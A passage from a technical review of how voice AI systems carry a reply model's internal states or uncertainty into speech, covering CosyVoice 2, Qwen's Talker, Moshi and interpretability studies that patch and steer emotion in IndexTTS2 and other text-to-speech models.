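The first term is CosyVoice 2's own embedding of the token, which is the same wherever the token appears. In the second, $h$ is the hidden state of the model that wrote the token, and $\phi$ is a learned linear projection that converts $h$ to the size CosyVoice 2 expects. The second term depends on context, so "1869" could arrive as a different vector after a hard question than after an easy one. CosyVoice 2 alternates between taking in five of these vectors and generating 15 speech tokens, so it starts speaking before it has the whole sentence.

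The Meta team built the system to fill silence. On spoken maths problems, a version that reasoned in text before answering left users waiting for 12.8 seconds. In the new system, a second language model with 0.5 billion parameters makes short remarks while the main model reasons. The input for its $k$-th remark is

$$X_k = [\,X_{k-1};\; Y_{k-1};\; \phi_{\text{in}}(H^{r}_{k-1})\,]$$

where $X_{k-1}$ is the previous input, $Y_{k-1}$ the previous remark, and $H^{r}_{k-1}$ the main model's hidden states for the reasoning it has done since then. The first remark depends only on the question.

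The main model starts each remark by generating a trigger token, first right after the question and then whenever it reaches a preliminary conclusion. If the speech runs out while the main model is still reasoning, the system forces another remark. If the reasoning finishes first, the system cancels any waiting remarks. CosyVoice 2 gets $h$ from the small model during the remarks and from the main model during the final answer.

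This reduced the silence to 0.36 seconds. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for the version that reasoned silently and 74.5% for one that didn't reason at all. Three annotators compared the new system with the silent-reasoning version on 50 problems and preferred the new one 85.3% of the time.

The remarks summarise the reasoning selectively and can leave out its doubts. In one of the paper's examples, a problem states that the shore is 64 seconds away. In its reasoning, the main model writes that "maybe" this means 64 feet and that it is "probably a typo". The spoken remark is "I've realized the distance to the shore is actually 64 feet", which is firmer and also wrong. This sentence alone would give a text-to-speech system no cue to sound tentative. However, CosyVoice 2 also receives the small model's hidden states, which might still contain the doubt.

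However, the training data make it unlikely that CosyVoice 2 learned to express the reply model's certainty. The team used an internal text-to-speech system to re-record every response from about 5,000 hours of dialogue in a single voice. If that system worked from the text alone, as such systems usually do, the delivery in the recordings didn't depend on the reply model's certainty. The hidden states could still have helped during training by giving clues about the next few words, which a voice needs for its intonation when it starts speaking before the sentence is complete, but this wouldn't be coupling. The reasoning in the training data also came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so any uncertainty in it wasn't the trained model's own.

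The paper doesn't compare the system with a version that lacks the hidden states. It measures silence, accuracy, intelligibility and sound quality, none of which would show whether the states affect the tone of voice. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with only 0.1 billion parameters, which might allow that comparison to be run with little compute. The system passes hidden states from a middle layer of the reply model to a four-layer voice model that generates Mimi codes. However, a model that small will have learned very few dates.

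### What Qwen's Talker receives

Alibaba's Qwen team has changed this interface more than once:

| Version | Hidden states of the reply | Features of the user's audio and video | Separate prompt for the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (March 2025) | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (April 2026) | Not listed | Yes | Yes, including a voice description or sample |
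| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash (September 2026) | Not described | Not described | Not described |

In the first three versions, the Talker receives both the text of the reply and the earlier conversation. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* bases its case for dropping the reply's hidden states on the equivalence of tokens and embeddings. Those are equivalent, since a model looks up each token's embedding, but hidden states also reflect the context and the other words the model was considering. The Talker therefore still has all the words, but it may have lost other information.

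The team kept the audio and visual features for tasks such as speech translation, where the translated voice should preserve the original speaker's prosody and timbre. While the user is still talking, the Thinker processes the input in chunks and sends its high-level representations of each chunk to the Talker, so these features may include some of the Thinker's interpretation of the question.

The Talker in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* handles text and speech tokens in one interleaved stream. At every point in that stream, the number of speech tokens per text token can't exceed the ratio for the whole utterance. If $S$ and $T$ are the total numbers of speech and text tokens, and $S_i$ and $T_i$ the numbers up to position $i$, then

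$$\frac{S_i}{T_i} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

This stops the speech from running ahead of the words. The Talker can have the text "1869" before it generates the matching audio, so it can pause first or raise its pitch.

The team trained the speech model on more than 20 million hours of speech, then on a better-quality subset. They next optimised it on pairs of outputs that human annotators had compared, and finally tuned it to particular speakers. The early data would have included real speakers' hesitations. If the annotators preferred fluent speech, the preference stage would tend to remove those hesitations, whether or not they meant anything.

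*Qwen3.8-Omni* presents a model aimed mainly at agent work such as video editing. It keeps the Thinker–Talker name, but its design and training sections cover only the Thinker, and its audio benchmarks score only text outputs. The latest published description of what a Qwen Omni Talker receives is therefore from April 2026.

### One network for words and sound

Moshi uses a single vector for word and sound. In other models, such as GLM-4-Voice, one network alternates between short runs of text tokens and short runs of speech tokens. When such a model generates the sound of "1869", the internal states that led to the date are already in its context, so it can use them without a projection or a second model.

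Information can also flow from the voice back to the choice of words. Moshi receives its own audio as input, so a hesitation in its voice could affect the next word it chooses. The two-part systems described above do not feed the audio back to the reply model. In the think-aloud system, the main model receives the text of each spoken remark before it answers, but not the audio.

JD.com's team argues that this kind of design weakens reasoning because the main network has to process sound many times a second. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* reports results that fit that view. Moshi answered 9.2% of the questions correctly on one spoken trivia test and 7.3% on another, while Meta's two-part system scored 40.3% and 38.7%. But the models also differ in age and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the shared network alone. Whatever the cause, Moshi has the most direct route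 from word choice to voice but gets most factual questions wrong.

### Style controls in commercial voice models

OpenAI and Google have not published the internals of their current voice models, so outsiders can't tell which of these links the models use, or whether composing a reply and speaking it are separate at all. Since at least 2025, both companies have let developers use ordinary language to request a style of delivery, such as a faster pace, an accent or a warmer tone, but this ability doesn't show how the models pick a style when nobody requests one.

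Alibaba sells Qwen3.5-Omni through an online interface. The model lets users control volume, speed and emotion by voice and clone a voice from a sample. Alibaba released its newest voice model on 30 November 2026. Yicai's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026), a short announcement, describes it as a full-duplex model that adjusts its answer as the user adds information, but doesn't explain how it works.

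Published comparisons of these products rarely measure the voice. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* includes a test with 30 Chinese conversations in which users give instructions, some of them about style. On a five-point scale for how natural and helpful the replies were, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 4.30 and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 4.26. But the scores came from another Qwen model, and Alibaba's team warns that they don't directly measure acoustic quality, so a model that said it would whisper but spoke at full volume could still score well.

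### What could reach the voice besides the words

Suppose again that the reply model gave 1869 a probability of 40% and 1859 a probability of 35%. The text alone doesn't preserve those probabilities, so any uncertainty about the date in the voice model would come from its own estimate, not the reply model's. In Qwen3-Omni, the voice model (the Talker) is also much smaller than the reply model (the Thinker), with 3 billion parameters compared with 30 billion.

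A voice model that receives features of the user's question, as Qwen3-Omni's Talker does, might get slightly more information about the Thinker's uncertainty, because those features could reflect whether the question is about something familiar. But the Thinker computes them before it writes the reply, so they can't reflect anything that happens while it chooses the date.

A written instruction could convey any doubt the reply model can describe, but the model has to detect that it is unsure and then write something like "hesitantly". It could also write "confidently" when the probabilities are 40% and 35%. In JoyAI-Talker, the instruction comes before the text it applies to, so the reply model sets the tone before it generates the date, although its chain of thought may already have determined the date.

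Hidden states could carry the numbers themselves. A transformer calculates the probabilities for its next token from its final-layer state $h_L$ and a fixed matrix $W$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h_L)$$

The state from which the model picks the date therefore contains the whole 40–35 split. A state from a middle layer, like the one MiniMind-O passes on, might not contain it, because later layers can still change the ranking. The projection into the voice model could also discard the split, since training preserves only what helps predict the recorded speech.

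A shared network has no projection that could discard this information, but the same limit applies. Moshi would learn to reflect a close choice between two dates in its voice only if doing so helped it predict its training speech. Recordings of people who hesitate when they are unsure might teach it to do this, if the questions they found hard are also hard for the model, but speech that a text-to-speech system generated from a finished script would not.

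## Tracing emotion through the language model that generates speech tokens

Whether a voice gets its style from the words, an instruction or another model's hidden states, a language model usually has to turn that style into speech tokens. Du, Shi and colleagues at William & Mary have studied this process most closely, in two 2026 papers. In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, they looked for the parts of the network that carry an emotion. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, they examined what the internal state contains at one layer. Both studies used a text-to-speech model called IndexTTS2 and imposed the emotion with a recording.

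### How IndexTTS2 receives an emotion

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *IndexTTS2*, describe the model, which they built at the Chinese video platform bilibili. A user supplies some text, a recording of the voice to imitate and, if they like, a second recording in the emotion they want. Leaving out two boundary markers, the input to the token-generating language model is

$$[\,c + e,\; p,\; E_{\text{text}},\; E_{\text{sem}}\,]$$

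where $c$ represents the speaker's voice, $e$ the emotion, $p$ the desired length, $E_{\text{text}}$ the words and $E_{\text{sem}}$ the speech tokens so far. The voice $c$ fills 32 positions at the start of the sequence, and the model adds the same vector $e$ to each of them. These 32 positions are the conditioning prefix.

Zhou and colleagues wanted $e$ to hold the emotion and rhythm of the emotional recording, but not the speaker's identity. During training, a classifier predicted the speaker from $e$, and they adjusted $e$ to make the classifier fail. This stage used 135 hours of emotional speech from 361 people.

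In IndexTTS2, the acoustic renderer receives the recording that supplies the voice but not the one that supplies the emotion, so any emotion from the second recording has to pass through the language model. This makes emotion easier to trace in IndexTTS2 than in CosyVoice 2, the model Wang and colleagues steered, where the reference recording also reaches the renderer.

Emotion can pass from the language model to the renderer through the speech tokens or through the model's final-layer states, which are added to the tokens. A version without those states scored almost the same for emotional similarity on emotion2vec (0.888, against 0.887 with them), and listeners' emotion ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.15 out of 5. The rate of misrecognised words rose from 1.9% to 2.8%. The tokens therefore seem to carry most of the emotion, while the extra states mainly keep emotional speech clear.

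### Matched runs and two scores

In the circuit study, Du and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same text and voice but different emotion recordings, one neutral and the other angry, happy or sad. They used 50 English sentences, one voice and one recording per emotion. They had the model pick the most probable token at every step, which removes random variation, so any difference within a pair comes from the emotion recording.

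Researchers who trace how a text model recalls a fact can check a single output, such as whether the next word is "Paris". An emotion has no such output, because it affects a sequence of up to 200 speech tokens. Du and colleagues therefore built two scores that summarise a whole run. The codec trajectory score averages the embeddings of the speech tokens that the model generated. The late residual direction score averages the final-layer residual state over the same positions. Apart from what they average, the two scores work the same way. For the second, write $\bar h(\tau)$ for the average final-layer state in run $\tau$, with $n$ for neutral and $e$ for emotional runs. The direction for anger is the sum of the neutral-to-angry shifts over all pairs $i$, scaled to length one:

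$$\hat d = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_i \left( \bar h(\tau_i^{(e)}) - \bar h(\tau_i^{(n)}) \right)$$

The score of any run is how far it has moved along that direction from the neutral run of its own pair:

$$R(\tau) = \left\langle \bar h(\tau) - \bar h(\tau^{(n)}),\; \hat d \right\rangle$$

A neutral run scores zero by definition. The direction is fairly consistent from sentence to sentence. The shifts in individual pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 with the overall direction, depending on the emotion. The token averages were less consistent for happiness than for anger, with average similarities between pairs of 0.76 and 0.94. Removing the ten most unusual happy pairs raised the happiness average only to 0.81, so there may be more ways to sound happy than angry.

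Neither score uses the audio. Both average over the whole sentence, so they suit an emotion that lasts throughout. Doubt on a single word, such as "1869" in a sentence otherwise spoken firmly, would barely change them.

With a score in place, Du and colleagues could patch. They copied an internal state from the emotional run into the neutral one and measured how much of the gap it closed. If $M$ is either score, the recovery is

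$$E = \frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{neutral})}{M(\text{emotional}) - M(\text{neutral})}$$

Suppose the neutral run scores 0, the angry run scores 60, and copying one state from the angry run into the neutral run raises the neutral run's score to 36. The recovery is 36/60, or 0.6. The reverse test copies the neutral state into the angry run. If this lowers the angry run's score from 60 to 24, the removal is also 36/60, or 0.6. Recovery measures how much of the shift the copied state can produce alone, and removal measures how much of the shift depends on that state. If the model held the same information in two places, patching either one could give high recovery but low removal.

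### The route from the prefix to the tokens

Du and colleagues first scanned the conditioning prefix in blocks of four positions. Positions 12 to 15 had the strongest effect, mostly when patched in the lower and middle layers. Across the three emotions and two scores, patching this block recovered 53% to 62% of the shift and removed 47% to 73%. IndexTTS2 adds the same emotion vector to all 32 positions, so the stronger effect of these four must come from how the language model uses them.

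When Du and colleagues copied all 32 prefix positions at the input to the first layer, they recovered and removed essentially the whole effect. This is expected because the prefix is the only part of the input that differs between the two runs, so copying all of it should turn one run into the other. The result is a useful check on the procedure, but the evidence about where the model reads the emotion comes from the narrower block.

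Information about the emotion then has to get from the prefix to the positions where the model generates speech tokens. Each transformer layer has two kinds of components that could help. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLPs (small feed-forward networks) transform the information at each position separately. The language model in IndexTTS2 has 24 layers, with 480 heads and 24 MLPs, or 504 components in total.

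Patching all of these one by one would be slow, so Du and colleagues estimated each component's effect first:

$$A_c = \sum_t \left\langle \Delta a_{c,t},\; \nabla_{a_{c,t}} R \right\rangle$$

Here $\Delta a_{c,t}$ is how much the output of component $c$ changes at step $t$ when the emotional prefix replaces the neutral one. The gradient $\nabla R$ measures how much the score rises for a small change in that output. A component gets a high value if the emotional prefix changes its output a lot, in a direction that raises the score. Du and colleagues kept components whose effect averaged above a threshold and was positive in at least seven of eight sentence pairs, then took the top 30% of those. This left 24 components for anger, 23 for happiness and 27 for sadness, about 5% of the model's total.

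The estimate is only a screen, and it was tuned to the score. The real test was to freeze the three sets and patch them directly in eight new pairs per emotion:

| Emotion | Heads and MLPs | Recovered | Recovered by random sets | Removed | Removed by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 15 and 9 | 81% | 28% | 78% | 24% |
| Happiness | 13 and 10 | 88% | 42% | 86% | 46% |
| Sadness | 21 and 6 | 74% | 34% | 75% | 40% |

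The percentages are shares of the shift in the final-layer score that the full emotional prefix produces. The random columns show averages over 20 random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLPs as the selected set, and the selected components beat all 20.

Still, the random sets did strikingly well. Overlap may explain some of this, since ten MLPs drawn at random from 24 would usually include several of the ten selected for happiness. But information about the emotion also seems to be spread through much of the network. In a stricter comparison, Du and colleagues matched each selected component with five unselected ones of the same kind, from the same layer where possible. On average, a selected component recovered only 4 to 6 percentage points more than its matches.

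The size of the circuit also depends on the chosen cutoff. For anger, the top 10% of candidates recovered 70% of the shift, the top 30% recovered 82%, and the top 90% recovered 87%. A cutoff of twenty-four components is reasonable, but it doesn't mark a natural boundary in the model.

Thirteen components appear in all three sets: eight attention heads, spread over layers 6 to 16, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 23. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 23.) The heads may carry information about the emotion forward from the prefix, and the late MLPs may then use it to make certain speech tokens more likely. This order is an inference, because Du and colleagues tested the components but not the connections between them. This kind of test also favors the late MLPs, because they write directly into the state from which the score is calculated. Dropping the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 from the anger set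 cut its recovery from 82% to 70%.

On their own, the 13 shared components produced 79% to 86% of their full set's recovery, and the remaining components produced 58% or 59%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the two groups must partly duplicate each other.

Du and colleagues tested whether the shared components carry the same signal for every emotion by swapping their activations between emotions, for example by putting the activations from a sad run into the shared components of an angry one. The score for the intended emotion fell in 47 of 48 cases. Anger, happiness and sadness therefore use many of the same components, but those components carry a different signal for each emotion.

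### From internal score to audible pitch

Du and colleagues next turned the patched runs into audio, with 24 pairs per emotion. Patching the anger components into a neutral run raised the pitch by 2.77 semitones, or about 17%, and made the voice 3.35 decibels louder. The happiness components raised the pitch by 3.57 semitones and made the sound brighter, with more of its energy at high frequencies. The sadness components lowered the pitch by 1.01 semitones and made the voice 3.04 decibels quieter. The emotional reference recordings differed from the neutral one in the same directions, and these directions held in every pair except one, where the sad voice didn't get lower. The pitch changes kept their direction when the model sampled its tokens at random, as it would in normal use, though happiness then raised the pitch by only 1.69 semitones.

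The change in loudness could have reached the audio through the tokens or through the final-layer states that go to the renderer. An and colleagues found that CosyVoice 2's tokens hardly respond to loudness, but IndexTTS2 uses a different tokenizer, which may keep more of it. Du and colleagues treat the audio as a function of the tokens alone, so their experiment can't separate the two routes.

The listening evidence is thin because it comes from one of the study's authors, who compared patched and neutral clips without knowing which was which. The author picked the patched clip as more emotional in all 24 trials and rated the two equally natural in 21. The effect is therefore large enough to hear, though an author knows what to listen for. As measured by emotion2vec, similarity to the target emotion rose clearly for happiness and sadness. For anger, the average rise was indistinguishable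 from zero, even though all 24 clips had become higher in pitch and louder.

The most useful experiment for the question of style and internal state was a comparison with ordinary steering. Instead of patching components, Du and colleagues added the final-layer emotion direction, $\hat d$, at every generation step. They chose the strength so that the internal score moved at least as far as it had under patching. The voice changed much less:

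| Emotion | Internal shift from patching | Internal shift from steering | Pitch change from patching (semitones) | Pitch change from steering (semitones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 51.0 | 56.9 | +2.77 | +0.74 |
| Happiness | 57.5 | 62.1 | +3.57 | +0.83 |
| Sadness | 32.4 | 35.1 | −1.01 | −0.17 |

For each unit of change in the internal score, steering changed the pitch only 17% to 27% as much as patching did.

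Du and colleagues report this gap without testing its cause, but the way the score works suggests part of an explanation. Any average final-layer state can be written as

$$\bar h = \bar h^{(n)} + s\,\hat d + u$$

where $s$ is the distance along the emotion direction and $u$ is everything at right angles to it. The score is exactly $s$. The state has 1,280 dimensions, so $u$ can vary in 1,279 of them without affecting the score at all. Patching brings over whatever the selected components produced in a real emotional run, including differences in $u$ and changes from one moment to the next. Steering directly sets only $s$, and it adds the same amount at every step.

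Where the vector is added probably matters too. After the last layer, the model only multiplies its state by the output matrix $W$ and picks a token, so adding $\alpha \hat d$ there changes the tokens' scores by $\alpha W \hat d$. If the top token leads the second by 3 points and the added vector raises the second by 2 points more than the top one, the model still picks the same token, even though the internal score has risen by the full $\alpha$. A change made in the middle layers can spread further, because later layers process it and later positions can use the result.

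The direction $\hat d$ separates emotional runs from neutral ones very well when the emotion arrives in the normal way, but a state with a high score won't necessarily produce emotional speech. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer speaking style from an internal score. For example, the final-layer state of a voice assistant might move in a "doubtful" direction whenever the assistant was unsure of a date, yet the assistant might still say "1869" in a firm voice. Only measurements of the audio could show whether the voice sounded doubtful.

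The comparison covers one direction at one layer and one strength, so it doesn't rule out making a voice emotional with a single added direction. In the other study from the same group, adding one at layer 16 worked rather well.

### Emotion features at layer 16

Patching shows which components matter but not what their outputs contain. Du and colleagues tried to find that out with sparse autoencoders. They generated 56,000 clips with IndexTTS2, one for each combination of 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices, and recorded the residual stream at layer 16 for each speech token. Layer 16 is at about the last of the 13 shared heads and before the five shared MLPs, so most of the emotion should have arrived from the prefix by then.

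The autoencoder turns each 1,280-number state $x$ into 4,096 feature activations, of which it keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the state:

$$z = \text{Top}_{32}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction $d_j$ in the residual stream, so the rebuilt state is a sum of at most 32 such directions plus a constant. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.129, so the features capture most, but not all, of the state.

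To find the features linked to an emotion, Du and colleagues generated another 43,408 clips in four conditions: happy, angry, sad and neutral. They counted a feature as active in a sentence if it fired on any token at all, and compared the same sentences in the same voices:

$$S_i = \frac{n_i^{\text{emotional}} - n_i^{\text{neutral}}}{N}$$

Here $S_i$ is the selectivity score of feature $i$, the two counts are the numbers of emotional and neutral sentences in which it fired, and $N$ is the number of matched pairs. If a feature fired in 95 of 100 angry sentences and 10 of the matching neutral ones, it would score 0.85. Most features scored close to zero because they fired about equally often in both conditions. The top six features for anger scored 1, meaning they fired in every angry sentence and no neutral ones.

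A perfect score is easier to reach than it sounds, because the same emotion vector is in the prefix throughout a sentence and a feature needs to fire only once to count. A feature that recognised the particular recordings used as references could also score 1, even if it had nothing to do with anger in general.

The top six features for the three emotions didn't overlap, even though the emotions share 13 components. A feature is a pattern in the network's state, and the same component, such as an attention head, can write one pattern in an angry run and a different one in a sad run. This fits the result of the swaps. The number of features depends partly on the method. When Du and colleagues trained a larger autoencoder with 10,240 features, the emotions split across more of them and became harder to interpret.

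### Turning features up

To steer, Du and colleagues add a constant $\alpha$ to the activations of the chosen features at every token. In the residual stream this amounts to

$$x^{\text{new}} \approx x + \alpha \sum_{j \in \mathcal F_e} d_j$$

where $\mathcal F_e$ is the set of features for emotion $e$. A positive $\alpha$ adds the emotion and a negative one suppresses it.

Turning up a single emotion-related feature in neutral speech raised the average pitch by 23.11 Hz, from 168 to 191 Hz (about 2.2 semitones). It also raised the average amplitude by 16%, but didn't significantly change the length of the clips. In a test on 20 neutral clips, turning the feature up generally made the voice brighter, and turning it down made it duller.

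This feature raises pitch, loudness and brightness together, so it isn't specific to pitch, although the paper describes such features as tied to specific acoustic properties. It may be better described as controlling vocal effort, since people's voices change in all three ways when they speak with more effort. A model would need control over timing most of all to sound hesitant. This feature didn't change the total length of the speech, and neither study measured pauses.

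Emotions differed in how many features they needed. One feature was enough to move neutral speech steadily towards happiness, but anger and sadness responded better to three or six. For the main test Du and colleagues used six per emotion and compared them with two alternatives. Global steering adds the average difference between emotional and neutral states, without any autoencoder. The random version turns up six features picked by chance. Twenty people rated the results from 0 to 5, without knowing which method had produced which clip:

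| Steering method | emotion2vec similarity: anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners: right emotion | Listeners: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| One global direction | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The selected features came first in every column, but their lead over the global direction is tiny. Du and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratings, and a difference of 0.12 points among 20 raters could easily be chance. The formula above is also a reason to expect a near-tie. Because $\alpha$ is the same for every token, six-feature steering adds one fixed vector to the state, just as global steering does, although the two methods find their vectors differently.

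The selected features have a clearer advantage when steering is strong. At a high steering strength, a speech recogniser misread 2.86% of words with global steering and 0.57% with the selected features, and global steering sometimes dropped words. The average difference between emotional and neutral speech probably includes things unrelated to emotion, which do more damage as the strength increases. At normal strength, neither method was consistently better at preserving the words.

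The study makes a good case that a handful of features is enough to control emotion at layer 16. Its case that emotion is spread over several features, rather than lying along a single global direction, is much weaker. That may be true of how the model represents emotion, but one direction did nearly as well as the handful of features at making the voice sound angry.

### The problem with the automatic score

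Listeners rated the random features 1.82 for emotion, far below the other two methods, but on emotion2vec's similarity measure they scored 0.892 for anger, only 0.02 below the selected features. That was higher than all four other text-to-speech systems in the comparison, which were explicitly instructed to use an angry voice. The best of these, Spark-TTS, scored 0.857.

An even odder result is that two methods of selecting anger features did worse than picking features at random. Steering scored 0.822 when Du and colleagues chose features by the size of their activations, and 0.825 when they chose by how often the features fired on individual tokens. Something other than anger must be raising these scores.

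*The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure itself. Random pairs of recordings scored between 0.92 and 0.98, which leaves little room for real differences in emotion. (Kuli's baseline, from another version of the classifier, was much lower, so the baseline depends heavily on the setup.) After correcting for this, the paper used the measure to compare a reference clip with two candidates, one with the same emotion and one with a different emotion. A valid measure should rate the clip with the same emotion as more similar. When only the clip with the different emotion had the same words as the reference, the original emotion2vec picked the correct clip just 3% of the time on CREMA-D and 20% on a second collection of acted speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

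In that test, the measure mostly reflected whether the words matched. Differences between speakers also interfered with it, which could matter for the steering results because Du and colleagues took both their voice samples and their examples of each emotion from the same collection, IEMOCAP. A system that copied those voices closely might score well whatever emotion it expressed.

The similarity scores are not a reliable way to compare the three steering methods, even though all three used the same texts and voices. Tsai and colleagues tested emotion2vec on sets of three clips with the same speaker and words, and the original version was right 50% of the time on one collection and 63% on the other. Newer versions did better, reaching 69% in the best case. On this evidence, a gap of 0.002 between selected features and global steering is meaningless. The human ratings are the only good evidence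 that either method beats random features, and the pitch and loudness measurements are more trustworthy than the similarity scores.

### One model and a supplied emotion

The circuit analysis covers only one voice, English text, three emotions and one recording per emotion. Some of the selected components might respond to something peculiar to the angry recording, such as its rhythm, so using a different angry recording might produce a different set. The sparse-autoencoder study is broader, with 20 voices, but nearly all of its work was also on IndexTTS2. That model already has a successor, IndexTeam's *IndexTTS-2.5*, and the component numbers can't simply be carried over to it.

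Both studies include a small check on LLaSA, a speech model built as a single transformer in the style of the text model LLaMA. In the circuit study, Du and colleagues patched the prefix of LLaSA-1B at layer 8, about halfway up its 16 layers (*Llasa+*, 2025). Over 30 sentences, the patch recovered 86% of the shift towards angry speech tokens, while a patch at a random window had no effect. This repeats only the first step of their analysis, for one emotion. They didn't look for heads or MLPs in LLaSA-1B, so it is unknown whether the model has a similar small circuit. In the sparse-autoencoder study, turning up six anger features in LLaSA moved its output steadily towards angry speech, but only on the emotion2vec measure.

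A broader limitation is that the researchers chose the emotion. IndexTTS2 received an emotion vector before it generated anything, and the vector stayed in place for the whole sentence. The plain-language summary of *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* presents the puzzle as how speech systems "decide to sound happy, sad, or angry", but the model didn't make that decision in these experiments. In that study, Du and colleagues measured emotion on 100 deliberately bland sentences, such as "The meeting started a few minutes late", so that the words wouldn't suggest a mood. This is good experimental practice, but it also removes the cues the model might have used to pick a style itself. If the model inferred a style from the text, it might use the same heads and MLPs, but the style would have to originate somewhere other than the emotion vector.

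IndexTTS2 does have an optional way of choosing an emotion from text, which neither study used. A separate, small language model, based on Qwen3, reads the text or a written description and assigns probabilities to seven emotions. Zhou and colleagues then average stored emotion vectors using those probabilities as weights:

$$e = \sum_{k} p_k\, \bar v_k$$

where $\bar v_k$ is the average vector for emotion $k$. If the small model gives sadness 60% and fear 40%, the voice gets a 60–40 blend. A model's probabilities thus feed directly into its tone of voice, which is more than most of the systems described so far can offer. But these are probabilities about which emotion suits the sentence. The small model never estimates whether the canal opened in 1869 or 1859, and its seven categories are anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and neutral. IndexTeam gives the newer model eight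 emotion controls, and doubt isn't among those either.

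## Steering the language model compared with steering the acoustic renderer

Unlike IndexTTS2, CosyVoice 2 lets the emotion in a reference recording reach both the language model and the acoustic renderer. Researchers have steered the two components separately and together.

### How flow matching makes a spectrogram

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CosyVoice 2*, describe how their renderer learns to turn noise into a spectrogram. In training, the network receives a blend of noise $X_0$ and a real spectrogram $X_1$:

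$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1$$

The blend is pure noise at $t=0$ and the real spectrogram at $t=1$. The network has to predict $X_1 - X_0$, the direction from the noise to the real spectrogram. If one point of the spectrogram is 2 in the noise and 10 in the recording, the blend at $t=0.25$ is 4 and the correct prediction is 8. To generate speech, the renderer starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions for ten steps.

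Three inputs guide those predictions: the speech tokens, a vector for the speaker's voice, and a piece of finished spectrogram. In training, that piece is the opening of the same recording, because the developers hide the last 70% to 100% of its frames. When the renderer is used, the piece comes from the reference clip. The renderer therefore continues the clip as if it were the start of the same recording, so a gloomy clip can affect its output.

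The renderer doesn't receive the text. It turns every speech token into exactly two spectrogram frames, so it can't lengthen a word or a pause. It can still affect pitch, loudness and voice quality.

### EmoSteer-TTS: steering the renderer

*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steered the flow-matching networks of three text-to-speech models, CosyVoice 2, F5-TTS and E2-TTS, without training them further. Unlike CosyVoice 2, F5-TTS and E2-TTS have no separate language model. They generate a spectrogram directly from the text and a reference clip, so their flow-matching networks also determine the melody and the timing of each word. Steering these two models is therefore not quite the same as steering a renderer.

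Xie and colleagues started with 6,900 recordings that clearly expressed one of six emotions or sounded neutral. They had each model read random sentences with these recordings as references, and stretched the resulting internal states to a common length. They then subtracted the average neutral states from the average emotional ones to get one difference vector for each position in time.

Some positions carry more emotion than others. To find the useful ones, Xie and colleagues took the vector from a single position, added it throughout a neutral run, and had emotion2vec score the resulting speech for the target emotion. They repeated this for every position and kept the best 200. They then combined those 200 vectors into one, $\hat s$, giving slightly more weight to the higher-scoring positions. (The "tokens" that the paper selects are these positions, not speech tokens.)

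During generation, they change the state $x$ to

$$\hat x = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert x + \alpha \hat s \rVert}\,(x + \alpha \hat s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The fraction restores the state's original length, so steering changes its direction but not its size. The code in the paper's appendix adds the vector only at the positions that hold the reference clip. The method thus edits the network's representation of the recording it is imitating, and the emotion spreads from there to the new speech.

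To erase an emotion, Xie and colleagues subtract the part of the state that lies along $\hat s$:

$$\hat x \propto x - \beta\,(\hat s \cdot x)\,\hat s$$

In the code, $\hat s$ has length one, so $\beta = 1$ would exactly remove the state's component along $\hat s$. The value used was 2.5, which turns a component of 4 into $4 - 10 = -6$ before rescaling, so "erasure" pushes the state past zero and away from the emotion.

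Steering at $\alpha = 2$ made neutral speech more similar to real emotional recordings. The similarity, averaged over the speech models emotion2vec and SenseVoice, rose from 0.055 to 0.275 in F5-TTS and from 0.065 to 0.280 in E2-TTS. The word error rate in F5-TTS rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, and at $\alpha = 3$ some speech became unintelligible. For interpolation, listeners rated how smoothly the emotion grew as $\alpha$ increased. F5-TTS scored 4.00 out of 5, CosyVoice 2 scored 3.56 and E2-TTS scored 3.38, while the best system trained for intensity control scored 3.50. For erasure, steering raised ratings of how completely the emotion had gone from 1.2–1.4 to about 3.6. When Xie and colleagues subtracted fear while adding happiness, emotion2vec's probability for fear fell by 0.33 and that for happiness rose by 0.28.

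The comparisons with other systems are loose, because Xie and colleagues scored the competitors on demonstration clips from their own websites. They also used emotion2vec to help filter the recordings and choose the positions, and then to score the results. SenseVoice is a fairer measure, and it gave similar numbers.

### EmoShift: learning the shift

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, worked on the language model and trained their steering instead of computing it from averages. They used the first CosyVoice, which already accepts a prompt such as "happy". They left the model unchanged and added a small layer at the output end of its language model, with one learned matrix $W_e$ for each emotion:

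$$h' = h + \alpha\,\epsilon\, h W_e, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001$$

Here the shift depends on the current state $h$, so it can change from one speech token to the next, whereas a vector made by subtraction stays the same throughout. $W_e$ was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on emotional recordings, which makes the tokens of real angry speech more probable when the prompt is "angry".

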